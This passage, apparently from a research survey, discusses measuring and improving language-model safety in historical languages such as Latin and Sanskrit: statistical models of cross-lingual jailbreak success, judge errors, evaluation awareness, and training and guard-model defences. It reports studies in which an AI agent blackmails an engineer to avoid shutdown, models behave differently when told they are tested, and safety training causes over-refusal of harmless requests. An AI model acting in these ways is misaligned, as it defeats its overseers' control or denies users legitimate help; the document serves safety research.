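Every row has the same totals, but the first two rows would be significant at the usual 5 percent level and the last two would not. Studies should therefore publish the result for each request in each form. The 20-point rise in answers other than refusals is far larger than chance would produce, however the requests overlap.

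### A statistical model of the causes

The worked example compares one model in two languages. Zhang and colleagues devised a way to compare many models, requests and languages at once. They borrowed it from item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the student is a language model, the question is a harmful request, and a correct answer is a safe one:

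P(safe) = σ(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼₗ) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*ₗ + *τ*ᵢₗ)]).

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The subscripts stand for request *i*, model *j* and language *l*. The terms are:

- *θ* is the model's general robustness. A higher value means safer answers to all requests.
- *δ* is how much more or less robust that model is in one language than in English.
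- *β* is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- *γ* is the extra difficulty of a language, shared by all requests and models.
- *τ* is the gap specific to one request in one language, after the other terms have explained what they can.
- *α* is how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero by definition. In an invented example, a model has *θ* = 2 and a request has *β* = −1 and *α* = 1. In English the sum is 2 − (−1) = 3, and the probability of a safe answer is 95 percent. If Latin has *γ* = 0.5, the sum falls to 2.5 and the probability to 92 percent. If a poor translation of this one request also gives it *τ* = 2, the sum falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. This last drop would barely change an average over all requests.

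The formula alone does not determine *γ* and *τ*, because raising *γ* for a language by 1 and lowering every *τ* in it by 1 gives exactly the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other requests, they assumed that most gaps are small and a few may be large.

One study tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at several levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 requests in MultiJail ten times in each of 10 languages. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, about 1.9 million in all (61 × 315 × 10 × 10).

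English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0 percent of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The 22 configurations come from only a few models, so they are not 22 independent findings. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe for 6 of 16. In a smaller run on XSafety, English was the least safe for 22 of 53 configurations. Those 22 included fewer from Grok and eight from GPT, so the pattern is not limited to MultiJail or Grok. Zhang and colleagues do not know its cause.

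This result is hard to explain with the simplest coverage account, since English has the most safety examples. The account could still be right if these models' safety training differed from what outsiders assume, or if requests written in English become less effective at getting a model to comply once translated. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely because other model families, given the same translations, were less safe outside English.

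The gaps specific to a request and a language were largest for weapons and for physical crimes such as theft, and smaller for subjects such as discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in these gaps, but bad translations were overrepresented among the most extreme ones. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a Bengali request that referred to an American identity number.

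### How Latin would enter the model

To add Latin as an eleventh language, researchers would translate the 315 requests and collect ten answers to each request from each of the 61 configurations, for a total of 192,150 answers. They could then estimate one *γ* for Latin, a *δ* for each configuration and a *τ* for each request.

In the worked example, the share of answers without harmful help fell from 95 to 91 percent. The function σ reaches 95 percent at 2.94 and 91 percent at 2.31, so if all requests were equally hard and *α* were 1, the old variety would add about 0.63 to the difficulty.

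Under the coverage account, *γ* should be clearly above zero, or *δ* clearly below zero in the models whose safety data least resembles Latin. Under the meaning account, both should be near zero for models that read Latin well. A few large values of *τ* would point to particular translations or missing modern words. Testing the framing account requires two more terms, one for the difficulty a framing adds in every language and one for any extra difficulty it adds in Latin.

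Unsafe answers can be partly predicted before any prompts are translated. Zhang and colleagues removed one language at a time and used the other nine to predict which answers in it would be unsafe. The AUC averaged 0.875, where 0.5 is chance. With no data on the missing language, the prediction relied on how robust each model was and how hard each request was. The same method could probably indicate which Latin answers are most likely to be unsafe, but it could not give the overall failure rate, which depends on the unknown *γ*.

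The estimates for Latin would be harder to interpret because the statistical model has no term for comprehension. If an AI refused a request after recognizing only one alarming word, the refusal would count as safe and make Latin look easier than it is. Researchers would have to remove requests for which the AI failed the comprehension check or add such a term to the statistical model.

The other difficulty is that missing vocabulary could affect most requests in the same way. In a simulation where half of the requests had a gap and every gap made them harder, 60 percent of the requests that the method selected as stable had gaps, compared with the 50 percent expected from random selection. With more balanced gaps, the method performed far better. If nearly every Latin translation loses a telltale modern word, the effect of that loss may be counted in the model as an effect of Latin as a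 whole. The odd-English control described above would help to separate the two effects.

### Judges that read the language poorly

The choice of judge can change results as much as the effect being studied. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the measured rate of unsafe answers from one GPT-4o mini configuration rose from 6.6 to 9.7 percent, nearly as much as the 4-point difference in the worked example. Xu also measured a lower success rate for optimized prompts with a second judge. Errors that are the same in both languages have little effect on the comparison, but a judge is likely to be less accurate in Latin than in English.

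Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of these that the judge catches and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The judge will report

*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*).

Suppose 9 percent of answers are harmful in both English and Latin, and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers (*f*). If the judge catches 95 percent of harmful answers in English (*s*), the measured rate will be 9.5 percent. If it catches only 60 percent in Latin, the measured rate will be 6.3 percent, and Latin will look about 3 points safer even though the true rates are equal. Latin scholars can label a sample of answers to estimate *s* and *f*, and researchers can then correct the totals.

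*ROK-FORTRESS* shows how far the accuracy of model judges can fall from one form of a prompt to another. The researchers compared 2,024 panels of three model judges with human labels. The best panel on the original English prompts scored 0.882 out of 1 on them, but 0.754 on prompts in Korean about Korean settings. Judges also refused to grade some items. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but returned a verdict on only 77.4 percent of the items. A judge that skips the most dangerous answers could bias the result, so researchers need to report how many answers it skipped.

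Small programs that only detect refusals have the same weakness. An existing multilingual detector scored below 70 out of 100 on African languages, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on those languages scored over 90. A detector not trained on Latin refusals may do no better on them than the existing detector did on African languages.

A judge may also rely on tone and mistake a polite, cautious answer for a safe one. *BABELSAFE* tests for this with 1,000 unsafe answers, each of which a model rewrote as a safe answer of the same length, tone, structure and level of detail. Latin scholars could prepare a smaller set of such pairs. They should label answers without seeing the judge's verdict, which can influence them.

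### Repeated answers and small samples

Collecting several answers to each request shows how often a model's decision varies. Researchers should use those answers to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten answers per request. Counting a request as a failure if any of the ten was harmful would push the failure rate in every language towards 100 percent, as happened with the optimized prompts.

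More answers cannot replace more requests. If a study puts each of *n* requests to a model *k* times, the uncertainty in the average rate of harmful help is

√{[variation between requests + (average variation within a request)/*k*] / *n*}.

Suppose a model gives harmful help 90 percent of the time on a tenth of all requests and never on the rest, so the average rate is 9 percent. Testing 200 requests once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.0 percentage points. Testing each of them ten times lowers it only to 1.9 points. Testing 2,000 different requests once each produces the same number of answers but lowers it to 0.6 points.

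The number of requests needed for a paired comparison depends on how often the two forms disagree. If 5 percent of requests drew harmful help only in the old variety and 1 percent only in English, a study would need about 290 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 4-point difference. If the figures were 8 and 4 percent, it would need about 590. The main tests by Huang and colleagues and by Xu used 50 requests, far fewer than either number. Translating 590 requests into Latin, with twins and independent checks, is perhaps the most work in a good test.

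### Requests that look like a test

People rarely ask for practical help in Sanskrit or Old English, so a model might classify a request in one of these languages as a test and respond more cautiously than it otherwise would. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested evaluation awareness.

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They put one of five short texts in the same language before each request. These texts ranged from one sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant to that sentence plus a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation.

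| Change in refusals when told of the test | English | Five Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | +10.6 points | +14.4 points |
| Harmless requests | +1.1 points | +4.5 points |

Refusals of harmful requests rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. The researchers also compared two texts that both said the answers would be logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by a safety team. The safety-review text raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points, although it did not mention a test. In the Indian languages, the models also became more cautious about harmless requests, so part of the apparent safety gain was over-refusal.

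The models in this experiment were told that they were being tested, so the experiment does not show that an unusual language can arouse suspicion by itself. Researchers could use the same design to test this. If Latin already makes a model suspect a test, announcing the test should raise refusals less in Latin than in English. Researchers would need requests that the model refuses only some of the time, because refusals cannot rise much if it already refuses nearly everything. Gemma-3-27B, for example, refused 93 percent of harmful requests in Kannada before anyone mentioned a test.

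Another check would be to give the model harmless Latin requests on ordinary subjects. If it answers them freely but refuses the harmless twins, the cause is probably the sensitive subject. If it hesitates over both, the language may be making it cautious.

### Languages in developers' own tests

Developers test their models for refusals before release, but the known lists of test languages include only living ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of the seven is historical, although Arabic and Mandarin are close to historical varieties. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports a narrower test, an abridged evaluation in English only. Other companies may test in different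 languages, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

Without product instructions or extra safeguards, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, it gave harmless responses to 99.53 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of the harmless ones. These rates combine all seven languages. If each language has equal weight, a fall of 7 points in one lowers the combined rate by only 1 point, so a good combined rate does not guarantee that refusals are equally reliable in each language.

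According to the card, Anthropic's reviewers also found that, in conversations about violent extremism, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to adopt an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise. A request in Latin can easily look like such an exercise. Running the same conversations with plain and historical framings, in both English and Latin, would show whether Latin adds to the effect of the framing.

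## Training and filtering methods that aim at meaning

When a model refuses a request in English but carries it out in Latin, its developers can change its training or add a filter. No one has reported testing any of the training methods below in Latin or Sanskrit. A method that only teaches the model to refuse in one more language could fix the problem in Latin but not in Sanskrit, so the most useful results are those from tests in languages left out of the training.

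### Refusal examples in more languages

The simplest remedy is to train models on refusals in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests this with 12 European languages. Six, including English and French, have a lot of text available, and six, including Slovenian and Latvian, have less. The researchers paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, then trained models to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. They started from two Llama models that refused far fewer requests because their refusal direction had been removed. The table gives average attack success rates.

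| Languages in the training | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, lower-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

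Languages left out of the training still gained most of the protection. The researchers conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and the 70B model's results support this. After English-only training, attacks in Slovenian still succeeded 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent after training in all 12 languages. In the 8B model, however, English alone worked better for the lower-resource languages than all 12 together, but the model often stopped answering in the language of the request. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40 percent.

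The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Latvian examples left attack success in Latvian at 8.1 percent, while English examples lowered it to 6.2 percent. A narrow coverage account, in which a model learns to refuse only in the languages of its training examples, cannot explain this result.

Refusals generally transfer best between related languages, but a developer could not rely on this for Latin. After training on French alone, attacks succeeded 1.1 percent of the time in Spanish and 0.8 percent in Portuguese, but 13.4 percent in Italian, down from 64.3 percent before training.

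The experiment probably makes the spread of refusals look somewhat easier than it is in practice. The models had full safety training before the refusal direction was removed, so the new examples may have restored an old ability. The test and training requests came from the same process and covered the same 14 types of harm. The preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal, so the model had no examples of harmless requests to answer. The evaluation measured general knowledge and fluency but did not include harmless counterparts to the harmful requests.

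Adding Latin to such a dataset would require specialist work beyond translation. The researchers generated over 100,000 samples per language and kept a harmful request only if two automatic classifiers both labelled it unsafe. Nobody appears to have checked those classifiers on Latin, so specialists would have to sort more of the requests themselves. They would also need to write harmless Latin requests to limit over-refusal.

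### LASA

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the need for new languages altogether. Their method, LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), uses safety examples in only English, Chinese and Korean. It has three stages:

1. Find the semantic bottleneck, the middle layer organized mainly by meaning.
2. Train a small added network, the interpreter, to label requests as harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer. The rest of the model stays fixed. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is small when the interpreter gives the correct label a high probability and grows quickly when it is confidently wrong.
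3. Train the model to answer with the interpreter's label available. If the label is "harmful", the system adds a short note before the answer, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Each example answer in the training data counts as desirable or undesirable. The loss falls as the model makes desirable answers more probable, and undesirable ones less probable, than a frozen reference copy does.

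Swahili was not in the training data. These are the attack success rates there, with the best result from any of the six ordinary training methods for comparison:

| Model and test set | Before training | Best ordinary method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translated HarmBench | 86% | 56% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translated HarmBench | 58% | 23% | 16% |

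With the ordinary methods, MultiJail attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded about 50 percent of the time on average. LASA's advantage did not extend to the Bengali translations of the HarmBench requests, where it did slightly worse than the best ordinary method on both models.

The Swahili figures are also the least certain, because the judge, GPT-4o, was least accurate in that language. Yang and colleagues manually checked 200 answers across ten languages and found that GPT-4o was right 96.5 percent of the time overall but only 80 percent in Swahili. Errors on that scale could shift the rates by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 56 to 13 percent.

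Training the interpreter on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average attack success rate of 8.0 percent, worse than the best ordinary method's 4.4 percent. Moving the interpreter towards the bottleneck lowered the rate. The model's middle layers evidently contained usable information about harm that ordinary safety training had not connected to refusal, much as the combined version of the coverage and meaning accounts would predict.

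LASA's effect on Latin would depend on how well the model knows Latin, because the interpreter is the harm classifier whose accuracy rose with a model's knowledge of a language and then levelled off. A large model that reads Latin well should be on the flat part of this curve, so safety training in modern languages should carry over to Latin with little loss. A small model, or one reading Old English, might be on the steep part, where the interpreter misses more harmful requests. Researchers could check this directly by using a general knowledge test in Latin to predict the interpreter's accuracy, then comparing the prediction with its actual accuracy on a set of labelled Latin requests.

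The prediction could be too optimistic because historical languages lack modern vocabulary. Yang and colleagues tested requests written partly in emoji. LASA cut attack success from 29 to 3 percent when the emoji closely matched the original words, but only from 33 to 11 percent when the model had to infer the meaning in several steps. One ordinary method lowered the rate to 4 percent in the second case. A Latin phrase that describes a modern device without naming it may need the same kind of inference.

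LASA uses a representation that languages share, so it does more than add a surface form. It is less clear whether the interpreter has learned to recognize harm or only dangerous subjects. Balani and Panda showed that a classifier can do well on easily distinguished requests without being able to tell similar ones apart. Yang and colleagues used only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and their tests of general ability covered knowledge, mathematics and conversation. An interpreter that recognized only dangerous subjects could pass all of these tests and still refuse a question about poisoning in Tacitus.

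### Consistency training

Models can also be trained directly for semantic invariance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two methods for training models to respond to a request the same way whether or not irrelevant text surrounds it.

The output version starts by recording the model's own answer to the plain request. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer to the altered request. The activation version works on the numbers inside the model:

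loss = average of ‖*h*(altered request) − *h*₀(plain request)‖².

Here *h* is the model's activation at one token and layer during training, and *h*₀ is the original model's activation for the plain request. The loss is zero when the two match everywhere. Because the altered request contains extra words, the researchers compared only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

For the training set they kept harmful requests that the model refused when plain and answered when altered, which gave between 830 and 1,330 examples. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output version cut attack success on one test set from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. The averages over two harmful and two harmless test sets show the cost:

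| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation version | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output version | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The output version was far more effective against attacks but left about a quarter of the harmless requests unanswered. Irpan and colleagues used only 191 harmless requests and deliberately chose hard ones that resembled harmful requests. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce the over-refusal, but they did not test this.

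They also did not test translation, though the method would adapt to it fairly easily. The plain request would be in English and the altered one in Latin, with harmless pairs as well as harmful ones. The output version would need a Latin translation of the English answer, or the model might learn to answer Latin questions in English. The activation version would have little to match besides the formatting at the end of the prompt, because a request and its translation share few other tokens. That may be enough to affect refusals, because Zhao and colleagues located the model's decision on whether to refuse at the end of that formatting.

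Any such training copies the model's mistakes along with its good decisions. Zhang and colleagues' Grok configurations were less safe in English than in Bengali, so matching Bengali to English would have made the Bengali responses less safe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only requests the model already refused in plain form. If a poor Latin translation loses the request's harmful purpose, training the model to refuse it teaches over-refusal.

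Consistency training comes closest to meeting the definition of semantic invariance, but only for the kinds of rewording in the training pairs. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mix of alterations, some of kinds the model had seen and some of kinds it had not. For old languages, researchers could train on Latin pairs and test on Sanskrit. If only the Latin results improved, the model would have learned one more surface form.

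### Teaching reasons

A developer can also train a model on explanations of why an action is wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's study of this method, which used fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The experiments measured an agent's own misconduct, not refusals in other languages, but the failure had a similar cause. Nearly all of the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were ordinary chats without software tools. The researchers concluded that in the agent scenarios, which looked quite different, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. This is the broader coverage account applied to types of task. In one scenario, just giving the AI a name other than Claude made misconduct more common.

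They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the test, which lowered the misconduct rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

Training on conversations in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. These conversations contained no dilemmas for the AI itself, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of situation. This model also did better than the other trained models in a broader audit of misbehaviour. The improvement seems to have come from the reasoning in the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles, the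 misconduct rate was 19 percent.

The result gives some hope for languages that safety training never covered. If a model learns why it should not help with a fraud, the reason applies equally to a request in Latin. But moving from giving advice to acting as an agent differs from moving from English to Latin, and a model could learn to write sound ethical explanations in English without using them elsewhere. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same English requests, one with bare refusals and answers and the other with reasons added. They could then compare the copies on harmful requests translated into plain Latin and on closely matched harmless ones.

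Kutasov and colleagues warn that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work and that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios. They also found that training on dilemmas much like the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A request in Latin may be just as far from the English safety examples, so a good result in English is weak evidence of how a model will respond in Latin.

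### Translating before filtering

A filter leaves the model unchanged and checks the request, the answer or both. One design translates the text into English and gives the translation to a classifier trained on English. The classifier needs no Latin safety data, and its developers can improve it without considering Latin.

The filter's accuracy then depends on the translator. If a user asks how Roman dyers coloured wool and the translator renders *venenum* as "poison" instead of "dye", the filter may block a harmless question. If the translator writes "dye" where the user meant poison, the filter may let a harmful request through.

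Some invented figures show how these errors add up. Suppose the translation preserves the harmful purpose of 90 percent of harmful requests, and the filter catches 95 percent of those and none of the rest. It then catches

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

of harmful requests. Suppose also that the translation makes 5 percent of harmless requests sound harmful, and that the filter blocks all of these and 2 percent of the others. It then blocks

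0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%

of harmless requests. Most people who write to a chatbot in Latin are probably students and scholars. If 10 of every 10,000 Latin requests were harmful, the filter would stop eight or nine of them along with about 690 harmless ones. Using two translators and blocking a request only if both versions look harmful would reduce the false alarms but let more harm through.

Whether translation helps depends on how well the classifier reads the original. Huang and colleagues' judge detected more harmful answers once they were translated into English. In Yang and colleagues' manual check, GPT-4o was 95.5 percent accurate on answers translated into English by Google Translate and 96.5 percent accurate on the originals, a difference of only two answers in 200. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* uses translation to improve the quality of answers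 rather than their safety. Translating requests into English and the answers back made the 8B model more fluent and correct in lower-resource languages, but did little for the 70B model. For Latin, a small English classifier would probably benefit from translation, while a large model that reads Latin well might do better with the original.

### Guard models and the languages they cover

A guard model is a classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, often in many languages without translation. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) list earlier guard models that cover 8, 17 and 29 languages and present one that they say supports 100. They trained it on only 13. To choose these 13, they translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, an older multilingual model, and sorted the languages into eight groups by the similarity of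 their average activations. They then trained on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, expecting the others to benefit.

XLM-R's pretraining text included some Latin and Sanskrit, so both are probably among the 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra tested the guard in 24 languages, but not in these two, so its accuracy in them is unknown. Their non-English test requests were also machine translations.

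Alibaba's Qwen3Guard reportedly covers 119 languages. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its tests beyond English and Chinese used two collections, RTP-LX and the PolyGuard set. These cover 28 and 17 languages, so even if they did not overlap, the tests would reach fewer than half of the 119. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) includes Sanskrit among the 133 languages of its benchmarks, but the guard's accuracy in Sanskrit could still be much lower than in English.

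Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, show how far apart coverage and accuracy can be. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on two kinds of statement. One kind was hateful but contained no slurs or insults. The other was harmless but looked hateful, for example because it quoted a hateful remark in order to condemn it. These are some of the results for two guard models:

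| Guard model and language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Arabic and Hindi are among PolyGuard's 17 training languages. Any such comparison would show some gap between the best and worst language by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 9.2 points for ten languages with 100 statements each and a true error rate of 10 percent in every language. Qwen3Guard's miss rates for English and Hindi differ by 68.5 points, which is far too much to be explained by chance.

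The Hindi result suggests that script matters, but the study has no matching set in Hindi's usual script to confirm this. Scholars often print Sanskrit in Latin letters with accents and dots, so a guard model that supports Sanskrit would need testing in both scripts. A larger guard would not necessarily help. Averaged across nine languages, Qwen3Guard's AUC for separating hateful from harmless statements rose from 0.65 in the 0.6B version to 0.81 in the 8B version, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

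The guards' high rates of flagging harmless statements matter to anyone who quotes unpleasant sources. The 0.6B version flagged about 65 percent of the statements that quoted or mentioned hate in order to oppose it, apparently because of the quoted words. Sabadin and colleagues work partly for a company that builds moderation systems. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary use, because they tested the guards outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. Even so, a guard that reacts to quoted words is following wording rather than meaning, and adding another supported language would not change that.

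### The cost to people who read old texts

Safety training also has a cost for harmless requests, and Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how it differs by language. They compared the answers of four models with those of versions without the refusal direction, using 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in each of six living languages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They define the safety cost in language *L* as

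cost(*L*) = P(the judge prefers the version without the refusal direction),

and the extra cost as cost(*L*) − cost(English). If the two versions were equally helpful and the judge never declared a tie, the cost would be 50 percent.

Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Most of those languages also gained less safety. Even in Chinese, where safety improved nearly as much as in English, most models lost more helpfulness than they did in English. Qwen3-32B lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there.

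Outright refusals explained most of the gap between the two versions on the hardest of the three test sets. On the other two, both versions usually answered, and the judge preferred the version without the refusal direction mainly because it gave more usable detail and covered more of the subject. The true difference between languages may be larger than measured. Ivanova found that removing the refusal direction left some refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. If the same happened in any of these six languages, the version without the direction would have kept some of its caution, and the measured gap between versions would be too small.

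Yoon and colleagues did not test translation or any historical variety of a language. If their finding extends to both, a classicist could lose detail without knowing it, because a softened line of Catullus, unlike a blocked passage, leaves no visible gap in the translation.

The blocked passages in Tekgürler's Ottoman memoir are the clearest documented case of over-refusal of a historical text. No comparable count appears to exist for Latin or Sanskrit, although much of the surviving literature in both languages could also be wrongly refused. Martial's epigrams are often obscene, Caesar describes massacres, and the Sanskrit *Sushruta Samhita* covers surgery and the treatment of poisoning. A filter that blocked 7 percent of harmless passages would leave about 70 gaps in a book of 1,000 such passages.

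Blocking such passages prevents little harm, since printed translations of most of these works are easy to find and few of the works contain anything useful for a modern crime. A blanket exception for translation would be too broad, because it would also cover harmful modern material. The test should be whether the translated text would give practical help with serious harm, as for any other answer.

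Scholarly translations could also reduce the drawbacks of the training methods. Bilingual editions print thousands of Latin and Sanskrit passages about war, sex and medicine beside modern translations, and nearly all are harmless to translate. Developers could use these passages as harmless examples, which both the refusal data for the 12 European languages and the consistency training lacked. For testing, they would need passages without a published translation, since a model may have memorized the famous ones.
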